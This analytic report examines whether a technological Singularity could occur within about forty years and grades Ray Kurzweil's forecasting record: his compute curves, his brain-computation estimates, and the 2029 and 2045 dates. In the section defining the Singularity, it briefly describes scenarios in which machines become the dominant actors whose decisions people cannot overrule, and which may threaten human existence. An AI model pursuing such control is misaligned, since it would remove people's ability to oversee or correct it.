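# Could a technological Singularity happen within a few decades, and how much should Ray Kurzweil's forecasting record count?

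## What would count as a Singularity within a few decades?

The technological singularity, usually called "the Singularity", is a hypothetical change in human affairs so fast and deep that people living before it could not foresee life after it. Greater-than-human intelligence would drive it. The idea dates back to the 1950s, and writers still disagree about what would cause the change, when it might come and what the word should mean.

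Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and author, is the best-known forecaster of the Singularity. In *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990), *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he has argued that machines will exceed human intelligence and, increasingly, that people will merge with them. He expects artificial intelligence to reach human level by 2029 and the Singularity to follow by 2045.

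### One word, several events

The word "singularity" first appears in this sense in *John von Neumann* (Ulam, 1958), an obituary. Ulam, a mathematician, recalled talking with his late friend about the accelerating progress of technology and "some essential singularity" that seemed to lie ahead, after which human life could not continue in its familiar form. In this paraphrase of their conversation, Ulam mentions neither thinking machines nor a date.

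Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, predicted in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a NASA symposium, that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly after. He saw four routes: computers that "wake up", large networks that do the same, computer interfaces so close that their users count as superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. He said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He thought von Neumann had had ordinary progress in mind, whereas he himself considered superhuman intellect essential to a Singularity. Without it, he thought, the world would merely get a glut of technical riches.

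Kurzweil's definition is different again. *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of his 2005 book, defines the Singularity as a period of technological change so rapid and deep "that human life will be irreversibly transformed". The chapter describes this period as the culmination of a merger between biological thinking and technology, after which humans and machines are no longer distinct. In a Q&A about the book, however, Kurzweil calls human-level AI and the merger "just the precursor" to the Singularity, which he says arrives when machines redesign themselves too quickly for unenhanced people to follow. He estimates that the machine intelligence created in 2045 will be a billion times all human intelligence in 2005.

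A forecaster could be right about one of these events and wrong about the others. Bewilderingly fast progress under ordinary human direction would fit Ulam's remark but not meet Vinge's test. A superhuman AI that left human bodies and brains as they are would meet Vinge's test but would not be the merger Kurzweil predicts.

The list of meanings has since grown. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) lists nine, including the point where growth stops accelerating and starts to slow, which is nearly the opposite of what Kurzweil describes. Eliezer Yudkowsky, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), sorted the literature into three schools and noted that their strong claims contradict one another. Kurzweil's school holds that technology follows smooth curves, so one can date its milestones. Vinge's holds that nobody can predict what minds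 smarter than ours will do. A third expects smarter machines to improve themselves explosively. Extending today's curves past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI conflicts with both other schools, and Kurzweil's sixteen-year gap between 2029 and 2045 is open to this objection. He replies that physicists draw sound conclusions about black holes without having been inside one.

Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, found that careful accounts of the Singularity all involve acceleration, a break in history, and superintelligence, meaning minds that greatly exceed the best humans in nearly every field. But Eden also found that the term is used for two incompatible scenarios, both set within about four decades. In one, machines surpass people and may threaten their existence, while in the other, people themselves become superintelligent.

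Evidence can settle the question only if the definition of a Singularity leaves out the mystery and specifies who does the work. In this report, a "Singularity-scale transition" means a shift, within about forty years, from a world run mainly by biological humans to one in which machines do most of the thinking, producing and deciding.

### Four claims inside the forecast

Such a transition bundles together four claims, each of which needs its own observable sign.

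Human-level AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people. Exam scores are weak evidence of it, since a system may pass an exam and still fail at long, messy jobs. It would be stronger evidence if employers could hand AI nearly any desk job in full, for months at a time, and get work as good as a skilled person's without anyone having to fix it. Vinge expected automation to be "replacing higher and higher level jobs" as this approached.

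Another claim is that AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, a feedback loop that the statistician I. J. Good named an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. This feedback is working if capabilities start to improve several times faster than they used to, and extra money, chips and staff cannot account for the difference. AI writing most of a laboratory's code isn't enough, because other parts of the research may be causing the delay. Vinge also wrote that a sign of failure would be hardware performance leveling off because engineers could not automate the design work needed to keep improving it.

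A transformed economy should show up in world output statistics. Economists often define explosive growth as at least 30% a year, compared with roughly 3% in recent decades. At 30%, output doubles in under three years. Growth would have to stay that high for several years to rule out a rebound from a slump. High share prices for AI companies would not be enough.

The last claim is that machines replace humans as the dominant actors, or merge with them. This will have come true if machines, or people who do most of their thinking on attached hardware, set the budgets, run the laboratories and command the armed forces, and unenhanced people can neither follow nor overrule their decisions. Kurzweil expected the nonbiological portion of our intelligence to predominate as we reached the 2030s. Replacement and merger might look similar in the economic data, though they would be very different to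 live through.

Any of these can hold while another fails. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Walsh (2016) expected superhuman AI in thirty or forty years but no runaway afterwards. One of his reasons is diminishing returns. If a system's first redesign adds half of its starting intelligence, and each later redesign adds half as much as the one before, it can improve itself forever without reaching twice its starting intelligence. The economy might also grow explosively without a runaway in research. Sandberg notes that extremely rapid growth becomes likely once mental capital can be copied, as software can. And people might keep ownership and control of such an economy.

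The order is not fixed either. AI already helps with AI research, so some acceleration could come well before AI reaches the human level.

Splitting the forecast into separate claims also lowers its probability, or at least shows how much each extra claim lowers it. Suppose a forecaster gives human-level AI a 70% chance by some date, and gives each of three further claims a 70% chance if the ones before it come true. Each step sounds likely, but the chance of all four is 24%.

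The four signs would be more useful if a Singularity came slowly. Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, distinguished a soft takeoff, which takes years, from a hard takeoff, which might take less than 100 hours and give no obvious warning. He placed Kurzweil among the soft-takeoff writers. The signs would probably appear years apart in a soft takeoff, so people could check them off, but in a hard takeoff the statistics would arrive too late to be useful.

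### Two forty-year windows

"Within forty years" can mean by 2045 or by 2066. In 2005, Kurzweil published 2045 as his date for the Singularity. The introduction to an article by Kurzweil uses the same forty-year span for a radical evolution of the human species "in the next 40 years". Forty years from today, at the end of 2026, is 2066.

A claim can be false for the earlier window but true for the later one. Walsh's thirty or forty years, counted from 2016, put superhuman AI between 2046 and 2056, which is too late for Kurzweil's forecast but well before 2066. A full transition in 2055 would mean that Kurzweil was right about the scale of the change but wrong about the date. The four claims can also come true in different windows. For example, human-level AI might arrive in 2029, as Kurzweil predicts, while the economy takes until the 2050s to respond. Vinge's forecast leaves less time, since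 his thirty years ended in 2023 and his outer limit is 2030.

### Three curves that start alike

Kurzweil gets his dates by extending curves, based on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, under which information technologies improve exponentially and the rate of improvement itself rises. His dates therefore depend a good deal on which kind of growth curve the world is on. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) describes the usual candidates as rules for how fast a quantity A grows, given its present size.

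Under exponential growth, a quantity A increases by kA per year, where k is a constant, so its percentage growth rate and doubling time stay the same. Under logistic growth, the yearly increase is kA − kA²/K, where K is a ceiling. The curve looks exponential while A is small, but the subtracted term cancels the growth as A nears K, producing an S-curve. Under hyperbolic growth, the yearly increase is kA^r, with r greater than 1. The percentage rate then rises as A grows, each doubling takes less time than the last, and the formula reaches infinity at a finite date.

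Suppose three quantities all start at 1 and all reach 2 after twenty years.

| Year | Logistic (ceiling of 4) | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 1.46 | 1.41 | 1.33 |
| 20 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 30 | 2.54 | 2.83 | 4.00 |
| 36 | 2.83 | 3.48 | 10.00 |
| 40 | 3.00 | 4.00 | infinite |
| 60 | 3.60 | 8.00 | undefined |

(The formulas, with t in years, are 4/(1 + 3^(1 − t/20)), 2^(t/20) and 1/(1 − t/40).)

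The three values stay within about 10% of one another for the first twenty years, so an observer whose measurements are off by that much could not tell which curve was right halfway through the forty years. By year 36, the hyperbolic quantity is nearly three times the exponential one.

Real data also leave it unclear whether AI progress is slowing down or speeding up. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes with 50% success. METR reads the series as exponential. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, instead fitted an S-curve to 15 leading models released between February 2019 and November 2025. Its inflection point, where growth begins to slow, fell in June 2025. Their curve fitted the points much more closely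 than METR's did, but they caution that the comparison is unfair because the two fits minimise different errors. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that, on METR's updated tasks, the horizon doubled every 196 days over 2019–2025 and every 131 days since 2023, which would suggest that growth is speeding up. Even the plotted points depend on a statistical model, and *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) offers one that predicts success better overall than the baseline method.

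The curves diverge over time. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, so an inflection in June 2025 implied that horizons would never exceed twice that month's level. The best horizons were then around two hours, which put the ceiling at around four. Leading systems in late 2026 often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so that S-curve looks wrong, though a later and higher ceiling remains possible.

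*A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) describes a process that reaches infinity at a finite date, and finds current exponential trends fully consistent with it. But a good hyperbolic fit doesn't guarantee a usable date, because fits over long stretches of history can leave wide error bounds around the date, as *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) notes.

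Exponential growth contains no mathematical singularity. Walsh contrasts 1/(1 − t), which becomes infinite at t = 1, with 2^t, which is finite at every date. Kurzweil agrees, and writes in *The Six Epochs* that growth rates will remain finite, "although extraordinarily large". He also claims "double" exponential growth, in which the rate of growth itself grows exponentially, but Ord shows that this too never reaches infinity in finite time. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. A hyperbola such as 1/(1 − t) may describe one period of history well and then stop applying.

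Kurzweil does not predict infinite growth, so the fact that such growth is impossible does not count against his forecast. But an exponential curve has no special point. The "knee" where it seems to turn upward depends on the scale of the graph, so a date such as 2045 has to come from a threshold that the forecaster chooses.

### How probable is "plausible"?

An event is plausible if it is probable enough to plan for. It can be plausible without being likely, which means more probable than not. The probability that justifies planning depends on the stakes. Households insure against fires they do not expect, and a change in who runs the world would justify preparation at a probability well below 50%.

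Ge and colleagues use "plausible" in this sense when they apply it to both continued exponential improvement and an approaching plateau. The two cannot both be likely, since each excludes the other, but a planner may have to prepare for both. Similarly, in 2005 Vinge called the Singularity "not at all a sure thing" and also the most likely of the non-catastrophic scenarios in view. These statements are compatible because the most likely of many scenarios can still have less than an even chance.

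## How does Kurzweil arrive at 2029 and 2045?

Kurzweil derives both dates by comparing computers with human brains. He tracks price-performance, the amount of computation that a fixed sum of money buys, usually in calculations per second (cps) for $1,000. He also estimates how much computation a human brain performs. He argues that human-level AI will arrive some years after $1,000 buys as much computation as one brain performs. He places the Singularity at the point when the computers built in a single year can perform a billion times as much computation as all human brains combined.

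The 2029 date goes back to his 1999 book, and he supplied the mathematics in a 2001 essay.

### A curve that outlasts each kind of machine

The law of accelerating returns starts from a feedback loop in which engineers use today's computers to design better ones. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) extended this to every evolutionary process, including biological evolution, but its best evidence came from computing. Kurzweil plotted speed per $1,000, adjusted for inflation, for 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. They belong to five hardware types, which he calls paradigms: electromechanical calculators, relay machines, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits.

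Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, covers only integrated circuits. Kurzweil accepts that progress in each type of hardware follows an S-curve and eventually stalls, but he claims that a new type then takes over, so computing as a whole keeps improving exponentially. In 2001 he expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to succeed it. Computing had already moved to a new type of hardware four times, but that doesn't guarantee that a successor will be ready the fifth time.

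Steady exponential growth makes a straight line on a logarithmic chart, but Kurzweil's points curved upward. By his count, price-performance doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by 2001.

He explains the bend with a small model. Let V be price-performance and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. V is proportional to W, and W grows at a rate proportional to V, which produces ordinary exponential growth. Kurzweil then adds spending on computers, N, which grows exponentially by itself. Knowledge now grows in proportion to N × V, so the growth rate rises exponentially too. This is his "double" exponential. (The solution he prints has the square of time in the exponent, which would make the growth rate rise only in a straight line. Solving his equations correctly does give a double exponential.) The formula he fits to the data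 is:

cps per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

It implies a doubling time of about 14 months in 2000, 11 months in 2020 and 8 months in 2045.

### From one brain to 2029

Kurzweil estimates the brain's computing capacity by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second per connection. The product is 2 × 10^16 calculations per second (cps), a figure that *Computer performance by orders of magnitude* traces to his 1999 book. In *A singularity q + a*, Kurzweil (2005) halved this to 10^16 cps and noted that some estimates are a hundred times lower. He expected supercomputers to reach 10^16 cps around 2010 and $1,000 to buy that much computing power by 2020. The 2001 formula is slightly less optimistic and reaches 2 × 10^16 cps in late 2023.

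Kurzweil calls sufficient computing power "necessary but not sufficient" for a machine to think, and he planned to model the software on the brain. In his 2005 book, he reports that the resolution of brain scanning is doubling every year and that researchers can already simulate a couple of dozen of the brain's several hundred regions. He expects effective models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s. Engineers would build the brain's methods into machines, and by the end of the 2020s computers would pass the Turing test, meaning that a judge conversing by text couldn't tell the machine from a person.

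Kurzweil arrives at 2029 by expecting the hardware to be ready by about 2020 and adding nearly a decade for software. The software estimate has much weaker support. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015), a reconstruction of the argument by a research group that studies AI forecasts, points out that Kurzweil shows software progress is fast in some sense but never measures it in years. His curves don't show whether the software should take five years or fifty.

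### A billion humanities by 2045

Kurzweil derives the later date from larger quantities of computing power, without assuming any new science. According to AI Impacts, he puts the computing power of all living people at 10^26 cps, which is ten billion brains at 10^16 each. He expects $1,000 to buy at least 10^17 cps in the early 2030s, and the world by then to spend $1 trillion a year on computation, or a billion lots of $1,000. Each year's new machines would therefore add at least 10^26 cps, matching his estimate for all living people.

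Kurzweil does not call this the Singularity, because he thinks it does not yet expand our intelligence profoundly enough. He sets the date in the mid-2040s, when he expects $1,000 alone to buy 10^26 cps and a year's production to total 10^35 cps, a billion times the human total.

AI Impacts could find no reason why a billion should be the threshold. If the machines made each year from the early 2030s equal all of humanity, it is hard to see why disruption should take another decade or more. The group suggests that the figure might serve as an upper bound, by which point something disruptive should already have happened. It also notes that Kurzweil counts the hardware made each year, although his comparison calls for all the hardware in use. It expects the two amounts to be similar if machines last only a few years.

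The 2045 date, unlike 2029, also depends on the double exponential. Going from 10^16 cps for $1,000 in 2020 to 10^26 in 2045 takes 33 doublings in 25 years, or one every nine months. If price-performance kept doubling every year instead, $1,000 would not buy 10^26 cps until 2053.

### How far the dates move

A thousandfold change in any of these quantities equals about ten doublings. The table shows when $1,000 would buy a given amount of computation if the doubling time stayed fixed. It starts from 2005, when, by Kurzweil's account, the computation that $1,000 could buy was fifteen annual doublings short of 10^16 cps. The sixteen-month column uses the rate Kurzweil gives in his 2024 book.

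| $1,000 buys | Doubling every year | Every 16 months | Every 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 cps (a brain, if he is 1,000 times too high) | 2010 | 2012 | 2015 |
| 10^16 cps (his 2005 estimate of a brain) | 2020 | 2025 | 2035 |
| 10^19 cps (a brain, if he is 1,000 times too low) | 2030 | 2038 | 2055 |
| 10^26 cps (all human brains) | 2053 | 2069 | 2101 |

Kurzweil argues that even an error of several orders of magnitude in his estimate of the brain's computing power would shift his dates by relatively few years. This is reasonable if computing power doubles every year, since a tenfold error then shifts the date by little more than three years. But estimates of the brain's power vary by far more than a factor of ten. AI Impacts' *Costs of human-level hardware* gives a range from 10^13.5 to 10^25 floating-point operations per second, which spans 38 doublings. Kurzweil wants a machine that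 does what each brain region does without copying its chemistry, which favours the lower figures but doesn't determine the exact number. Errors in the brain estimate and the doubling time also multiply each other.

The 2045 date is more sensitive to the assumed doubling time than the 2029 date. If doublings take two years instead of one, brain-level hardware arrives 15 years later and the 10^26 mark is reached 48 years later.

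### The forecast for 2019

In 1999 Kurzweil made a prediction that directly tests the hardware half of the argument. He wrote that by 2019 a $1,000 computer would match the brain's 20 million billion cps, although elsewhere in the same book he put the price at $4,000 (both in 1999 dollars).

The result depends on what counts as a calculation. Chips perform more operations per second on shorter numbers, so the same chip's speed can be many times higher with 8-bit numbers than with 32-bit ones. The table compares Nvidia's GeForce RTX 2080 Ti, a top consumer graphics card in 2019, with the RTX 5090, launched in 2025 and still Nvidia's leading consumer card in 2026. It uses launch prices and peak speeds, without adjusting for inflation. The last row, from Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar*, shows a Google chip at Google's own procurement cost.

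| Hardware | Precision | cps per $1,000 | Shortfall from 2 × 10^16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 2080 Ti ($999) | 32-bit | 1.3 × 10^13 | 1,500 times |
| RTX 2080 Ti ($999) | 8-bit | 2.2 × 10^14 | 93 times |
| RTX 5090 ($1,999) | 32-bit | 5.2 × 10^13 | 380 times |
| RTX 5090 ($1,999) | 8-bit | 4.2 × 10^14 | 48 times |
| Google TPU v6e | 8-bit | 4.5 × 10^14 | 44 times |

The forecast failed at either precision. Even on a generous reading, with 8-bit numbers and a budget of $4,000 in 1999 dollars (about $6,100 in 2019), the hardware of 2019 fell short by a factor of about 15. In 2026, $1,000 still buys far less computing power than the target. The 2001 formula gives about 10^17 cps for 2026, more than 200 times what the RTX 5090 delivers at 8 bits.

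Measured trends explain the miss. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance* found that 32-bit operations per dollar doubled every 2.46 years across graphics processors, and every 2.07 years for those used in machine learning. Epoch AI's newer series, which covers AI chips bought from 2023 to 2025 and weights them by spending, shows growth of 49% a year. That is a doubling time of 1.7 years, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.4 to 2.3 years. Price-performance was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as Nvidia's Blackwell generation took over. At 1.7 years per doubling, $1,000 would buy 2 × 10^16 8-bit cps in the mid-2030s, about sixteen years later than Kurzweil predicted.

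These series count only purchase prices. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) notes that they leave out running costs, such as electricity and cooling, and software advances, which often bring large speedups.

Kurzweil's own numbers look better, partly because he plots the best machine of each year instead of the average purchase. In the 2024 book, he reports that a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing power as in 2005, after inflation. That gain is impressive, but the annual doubling he described in 2005 would have produced about 260,000 times as much by 2023. His stated doubling time has lengthened from twelve months to sixteen, though under a double exponential it should have shrunk.

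*Super-exponential versus exponential growth in compute price* defends Kurzweil's long-run plot. It adds AMD's RX 7600, a 2023 graphics card, and finds the trend essentially unbroken. But that card performs about 22 trillion 32-bit cps and launched at $269, which works out at 8 × 10^13 cps for $1,000. Kurzweil's formula gives about 10^16 for 2023, which is over a hundred times more, or seven doublings. A gap of that size is easy to overlook on a chart covering more than a century of computing.

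Higher spending has made up for some of the lag. Epoch AI's quarterly figures imply that buyers spent about $39 billion on AI chips in 2023 and $196 billion in 2025, and that the total performance they bought rose about twelvefold. The chips sold in 2025 added roughly 3 × 10^22 cps, counted in 8-bit operations, or three million brains on Kurzweil's estimate. If that growth continued, a year's output of chips would match all human brains around 2032, as he forecast. But spending would then have to approach $40 trillion a year, about a third of today's world output. If spending levelled off at the $1 trillion a year he assumed, and price-performance still doubled every 1.7 years, a year's output would match all human brains around 2041 and reach his threshold for the Singularity around 2092.

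### Did the milestones already slow down?

Kurzweil also supports the law with a history much longer than computing's. In his 2005 book, he plots major events, from the origin of life to the World Wide Web, against the time that passed before the next one. On logarithmic scales they form a fairly straight line, with the gaps shrinking from billions of years to decades. One version uses 28 "canonical milestones" that the physicist Theodore Modis distilled from earlier lists.

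In *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, Modis (2024) draws the opposite conclusion from his own milestones. He assumes that all the milestones are about equally important, and that each adds complexity in inverse proportion to the wait before the next. He then fits an exponential and a logistic curve, which describe the past about equally well, except that the exponential overshoots the latest point. The exponential predicted new milestones in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, but Modis says that none appeared. The logistic puts the next two around 2033 and 2078, and implies that change is now at its fastest and will slow.

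Kurzweil usually replies to S-curves by saying that another one follows, but that does not help him here because Modis's curve covers every paradigm at once. The missing milestones are evidence against a steady acceleration of world-changing events, but they are weaker evidence for the logistic curve. Modis decides what counts as a milestone, and someone who counted modern AI as one would already have a milestone that the logistic curve did not predict until 2033. The fitted curve's midpoint is also at the very edge of the data, so a few new points could move the ceiling a long way. The S-curve that Ge and colleagues fitted to AI time horizons had the same weakness.

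Another objection to both Kurzweil and Modis is that people choose milestones in hindsight, remembering the recent past in detail and compressing the distant past. Suppose a historian picks events so that each is half as old as the one before: 8,000 years ago, then 4,000, 2,000 and 1,000. The gap after each event is always half its age, so the points form a straight line on Kurzweil's chart, whatever happened in history. The gaps also shrink towards zero at the date when the historian makes the list, so a historian in 1900 could have drawn the same line and placed the climax in 1900.

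Kurzweil answers that the line does not depend on his own selection, since fifteen lists, including ones from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the American Museum of Natural History, show the same acceleration. Combining lists cancels the quirks of individual compilers but not a bias they share, and all of them looked back from roughly the same time. His dates don't depend on the milestones, though, because he gets both 2029 and 2045 from computing power.

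### Was the second exponential ever there?

The upward bend in the computing curve does affect the dates, and it too may come from the way Kurzweil drew the curve. He fitted a single formula to both the slowly improving machines from before 1950 and the rapidly improving chips that came later. Any formula that bends upward to fit both groups will keep bending upward afterwards. But the growth rate may have increased only once, when electronics replaced moving parts, with ordinary exponential growth since then.

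Chip engineers had good reasons to expect the second outcome, but Kurzweil extended the curve without asking what had produced it. The rapid gains of the 1990s relied on transistors being able to switch faster as they shrank without producing more heat per unit of area. Engineers already expected this to end, and in the mid-2000s it did. Clock speeds levelled off, and designers turned to running many calculations in parallel.

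He would reply that a new paradigm did arrive, as the law requires. Parallel graphics processors and specialised AI chips have kept price-performance growing exponentially. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's GB300 is about 37 times as cost-effective as the company's P100 from 2016. This supports his claim that exponential growth survives changes of hardware design, but not his claim that growth keeps getting faster, which his argument for 2045 depends on.

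### Does computing power bring intelligence?

In their 2011 essay "The Singularity Isn't Near", Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves disputed the software half of the argument. They accepted that hardware might keep improving but denied that software would keep pace. They thought human-level software required a deep scientific understanding of the mind. They expected a "complexity brake", in which scientists find more special cases as they learn more about a natural system such as the brain, and each further advance becomes harder.

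Kurzweil replied within days. He argued that understanding the brain cannot require endless special theories, because the genome that specifies it is small. He estimated that the genome compresses to about 50 million bytes, roughly half of which concern the brain. He concluded that the cortex must repeat a few basic patterns many times and fill in the detail by learning. He also pointed out that algorithms improve quickly, and on some problems they improve more than hardware does.

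The genome argument is good evidence that a learning system can start from a compact design, but it is little help in estimating how long people will take to find one. AI Impacts thinks the crux is how fast understanding grows, and says that settling the matter would require better measures of progress in neuroscience and of how much that progress matters for AI.

Nobody had working models of all the brain's regions by the mid-2020s, so Allen and Greaves were right to distrust that timetable. They were wrong, though, to assume that understanding had to come first. AI advanced through networks that learned from data and that their builders did not fully understand.

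### A trend or a destiny?

In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) distinguish writers who consider an AI transformation likely if current trends continue from those who consider it inevitable, and they treat Kurzweil as the most ambitious of the second group. He starts with computer hardware, extends the pattern back to the first atoms and forward until intelligence saturates the universe, and calls the outcome our destiny. They object that, extended this far, the law describes a purpose built into history rather than a measured trend. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) also reads the law as a claim that the Singularity is "not just likely but inevitable".

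Fisher and Severini also describe an earlier law of this kind. In 1904 the historian Henry Adams noticed that coal output kept doubling, formulated a "Law of Acceleration", and later extended it to human thought. He expected the curve of progress to become vertical by 2025 at the latest.

Kurzweil's defence is an analogy with gases. Nobody can predict the path of one molecule, but we can use the laws of thermodynamics to predict how the whole gas behaves. He argues that the overall progress of information technology is likewise predictable, even though individual projects and companies are not. The history of computing gives this some support, since the price of computing fell through wars, depressions and the dot-com crash.

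The analogy fails because chip companies, unlike molecules, plan around expected trends and stop investing when returns fall. Kurzweil quotes Randy Isaac, an IBM research head, who called Moore's law "a set of industry expectations and goals", but Kurzweil rejects that explanation in favour of a deeper one. If Isaac was right, the trend lasts as long as firms can afford to pursue it. Kurzweil's curves can then support a forecast of what happens if firms can keep investing, but they can't show that firms will be able to.

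### What neural networks confirmed

The success of large neural networks is the best evidence for Kurzweil's emphasis on computation. In the 2024 book, Kurzweil recalls visiting Frank Rosenblatt, a pioneer of neural networks, in 1964. Rosenblatt's single-layer network could recognise printed letters but failed when their size or font changed. Rosenblatt thought adding layers would solve the problem, but he died in 1971 without testing the idea. Kurzweil calculates that a dollar bought about 2.8 billion times as much computation in 2016 as in 1969, and he credits this increase with making many-layered networks practical.

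In 2020, researchers at OpenAI described this connection more exactly, reporting that a language model's prediction error falls smoothly as developers use more computation to train it. The error falls by only about a tenth for every tenfold increase in computation, so steady progress needs exponentially growing resources. Kurzweil had counted on such growth when many AI researchers were looking for cleverer rules.

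But the networks did not confirm his brain comparison. *Computer performance by orders of magnitude* lists Tianhe-2, a Chinese supercomputer, at 33.9 × 10^15 operations per second in June 2013, well above his estimate for a brain. He had forecast supercomputers of that class for around 2010, and was nearly right. No human-level AI followed, because nobody yet had the methods or the training data to make use of such machines. When language models did become capable, their developers trained them on thousands of chips for months, at a cost of millions of dollars and later far more. Kurzweil's whole schedule depends on when $1,000 will buy as much computing as a brain performs, but that threshold played no visible part in the models' development.

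AI advanced without $1,000 computers that matched the brain, so Kurzweil's missed hardware forecast for 2019 does not by itself push back 2029. For the same reason, if human-level AI does arrive in 2029, that will not show that his curve predicted it. The scaling results cover machines far below the 10^35 cps he attaches to 2045, so they offer no evidence that anything special happens at that level.

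## How accurate have Kurzweil's forecasts been?

Kurzweil has published hundreds of predictions with dates attached, including the one about a $1,000 computer equivalent to the brain. He says 86% of his predictions for 2009 were correct. Other graders have put the accuracy of his forecasts at between about 3% and 54%. The graders disagree more about which statements to count and how much of a statement has to be true than about what happened.

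Strict scoring counts a prediction as true only if all of it held by its date, while lenient scoring gives credit for partial or late success, or for getting the direction right. Most of the scores concern Kurzweil's 1999 book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which describes life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099 in the present tense. This style often puts a bold forecast, a safe one and a decorative detail in the same sentence, so strict and lenient graders can reach very different scores.

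### Two self-assessments of one book

In early 2010 the blogger Michael Anissimov listed seven of the predictions for 2009 that seemed wrong. Kurzweil objected that the book had made 108. By his count, 89 were entirely correct by the end of 2009 and 13 were "essentially correct", meaning they would come true within a few years, for a total of 102, or 94%. Of the other 6, he rated 3 as partly correct, 2 as about ten years off, and 1, which he called tongue in cheek, as wrong.

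In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, dated October, Kurzweil (2010) counted 147 of his predictions for 2009. He graded 115 as entirely correct, 12 as essentially correct, 17 as partially correct and 3 as wrong. The well-known 86% accuracy figure combines the first two groups, which total 127.

His score had dropped by eight points in a few months because he had divided the same text into more pieces and rated 17 of them "partially correct", up from 3. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at the University of Oxford, later counted 63 paragraphs of predictions in the same chapter, and for another study divided them into 172 statements. The percentage depends on how the text is divided, because a paragraph with one error can count as a single miss or as several hits and one miss.

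Kurzweil defends the "essentially correct" group by saying that the book gave its dates by decade. He illustrates the point with his $20,000 bet against the software pioneer Mitch Kapor, which Kurzweil wins if a computer passes the Turing test by 2029. In a film Kurzweil made, a machine fails the test in 2029 and passes in 2033. Kapor would win the bet, but Kurzweil argues that his own vision would still have been right, because his critics expect a machine to pass decades or centuries later, if ever.

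That is a fair way to judge a vision of the long-term future, but it fits less well with Kurzweil's reason for forecasting, which is that most inventions fail because their timing is wrong. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (2010), by the science journalist John Rennie, points out that a business that planned around his dates for driverless cars or translating telephones could have been in trouble.

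But counting late predictions as correct adds little to his high score. Without the 12 he graded "essentially correct", he would still have 78%. The rest depends on how he interprets ordinary words. He graded as correct the prediction that personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry", and his evidence includes music players clipped to sleeves and a travel jacket with 18 pockets for gadgets. He graded "Most portable computers do not have keyboards" as correct because he counted cameras and music players as portable computers. He also predicted that people would typically have at least a dozen networked computers on and around their bodies. To get close to a dozen, he counted the printer on the desk, and he expected to make up the difference soon by counting each core of a multi-core chip as a separate computer.

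Kurzweil gave himself partial credit even for a plain miss. He had predicted that people would create most of their text by dictation in 2009. He graded this "partially correct", citing dictation apps that had become popular on phones late that year.

Rennie's article examines in detail Kurzweil's defence of his prediction that three-dimensional chips would be in common use by 2009. In his early reply, Kurzweil claimed that many if not most new chips were already three-dimensional. Rennie cites a 2008 market survey that projected that even by 2015 such chips would make up only about a quarter of the memory market and 6% of the rest. In the October document, Kurzweil narrowed his claim to image sensors and chips with tiny mechanical parts, but still denied that the prediction was false.

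Rennie complains more broadly that many of the forecasts are wrong if taken literally and trivial if taken loosely. In 2005 Kurzweil told an audience that computers would disappear by 2010. They did not literally disappear. If he meant that phones and other small devices would take over some of their work, that was already happening, as BlackBerry and Treo smartphones had been on sale since 2002.

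Rennie chose his own examples and gave no overall score, so his article can show that Kurzweil grades himself generously but not how often the forecasts failed. Kurzweil complains that critics pick out his misses, and mentions one who listed five misses and only three hits. A grader can avoid this bias by scoring every prediction or a random sample.

### Armstrong's volunteers

In 2012 Armstrong drew ten of the 63 paragraphs at random and graded them himself, allowing predictions until the end of 2011 to come true. Five were true to some extent, four were false to some extent, and one he could not classify. He then assumed that Kurzweil had a fixed rate of success and that, before the test, every rate from 0 to 100% was equally likely. The results implied an expected rate of just over 54%. A sample of ten leaves a wide margin of error, but Kurzweil's own figure of 86% was in the 99th percentile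 of the possible rates. It was still in the 94th after Armstrong changed the two most doubtful grades in Kurzweil's favour.

Other readers graded the same ten paragraphs when Armstrong published them. One gave Kurzweil four out of ten and thought that was generous. Another gave 10–20% and explained that their score differed from Armstrong's because he had marked a paragraph "weakly true" if most of it was right, while they wanted every part to be basically right.

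For *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), Armstrong recruited volunteers to grade the whole chapter, divided into 172 statements, on a five-point scale of true, weakly true, cannot decide, weakly false and false. A companion post, *Assessing Kurzweil: the gory details*, gives the rules. Predictions again had until the end of 2011 to come true. Graders were not to give ambiguous statements the benefit of the doubt or penalize trivial ones. They were also to ask whether someone who believed the statement in 1999 could have profited from it, to exclude statements that only make sense in hindsight.

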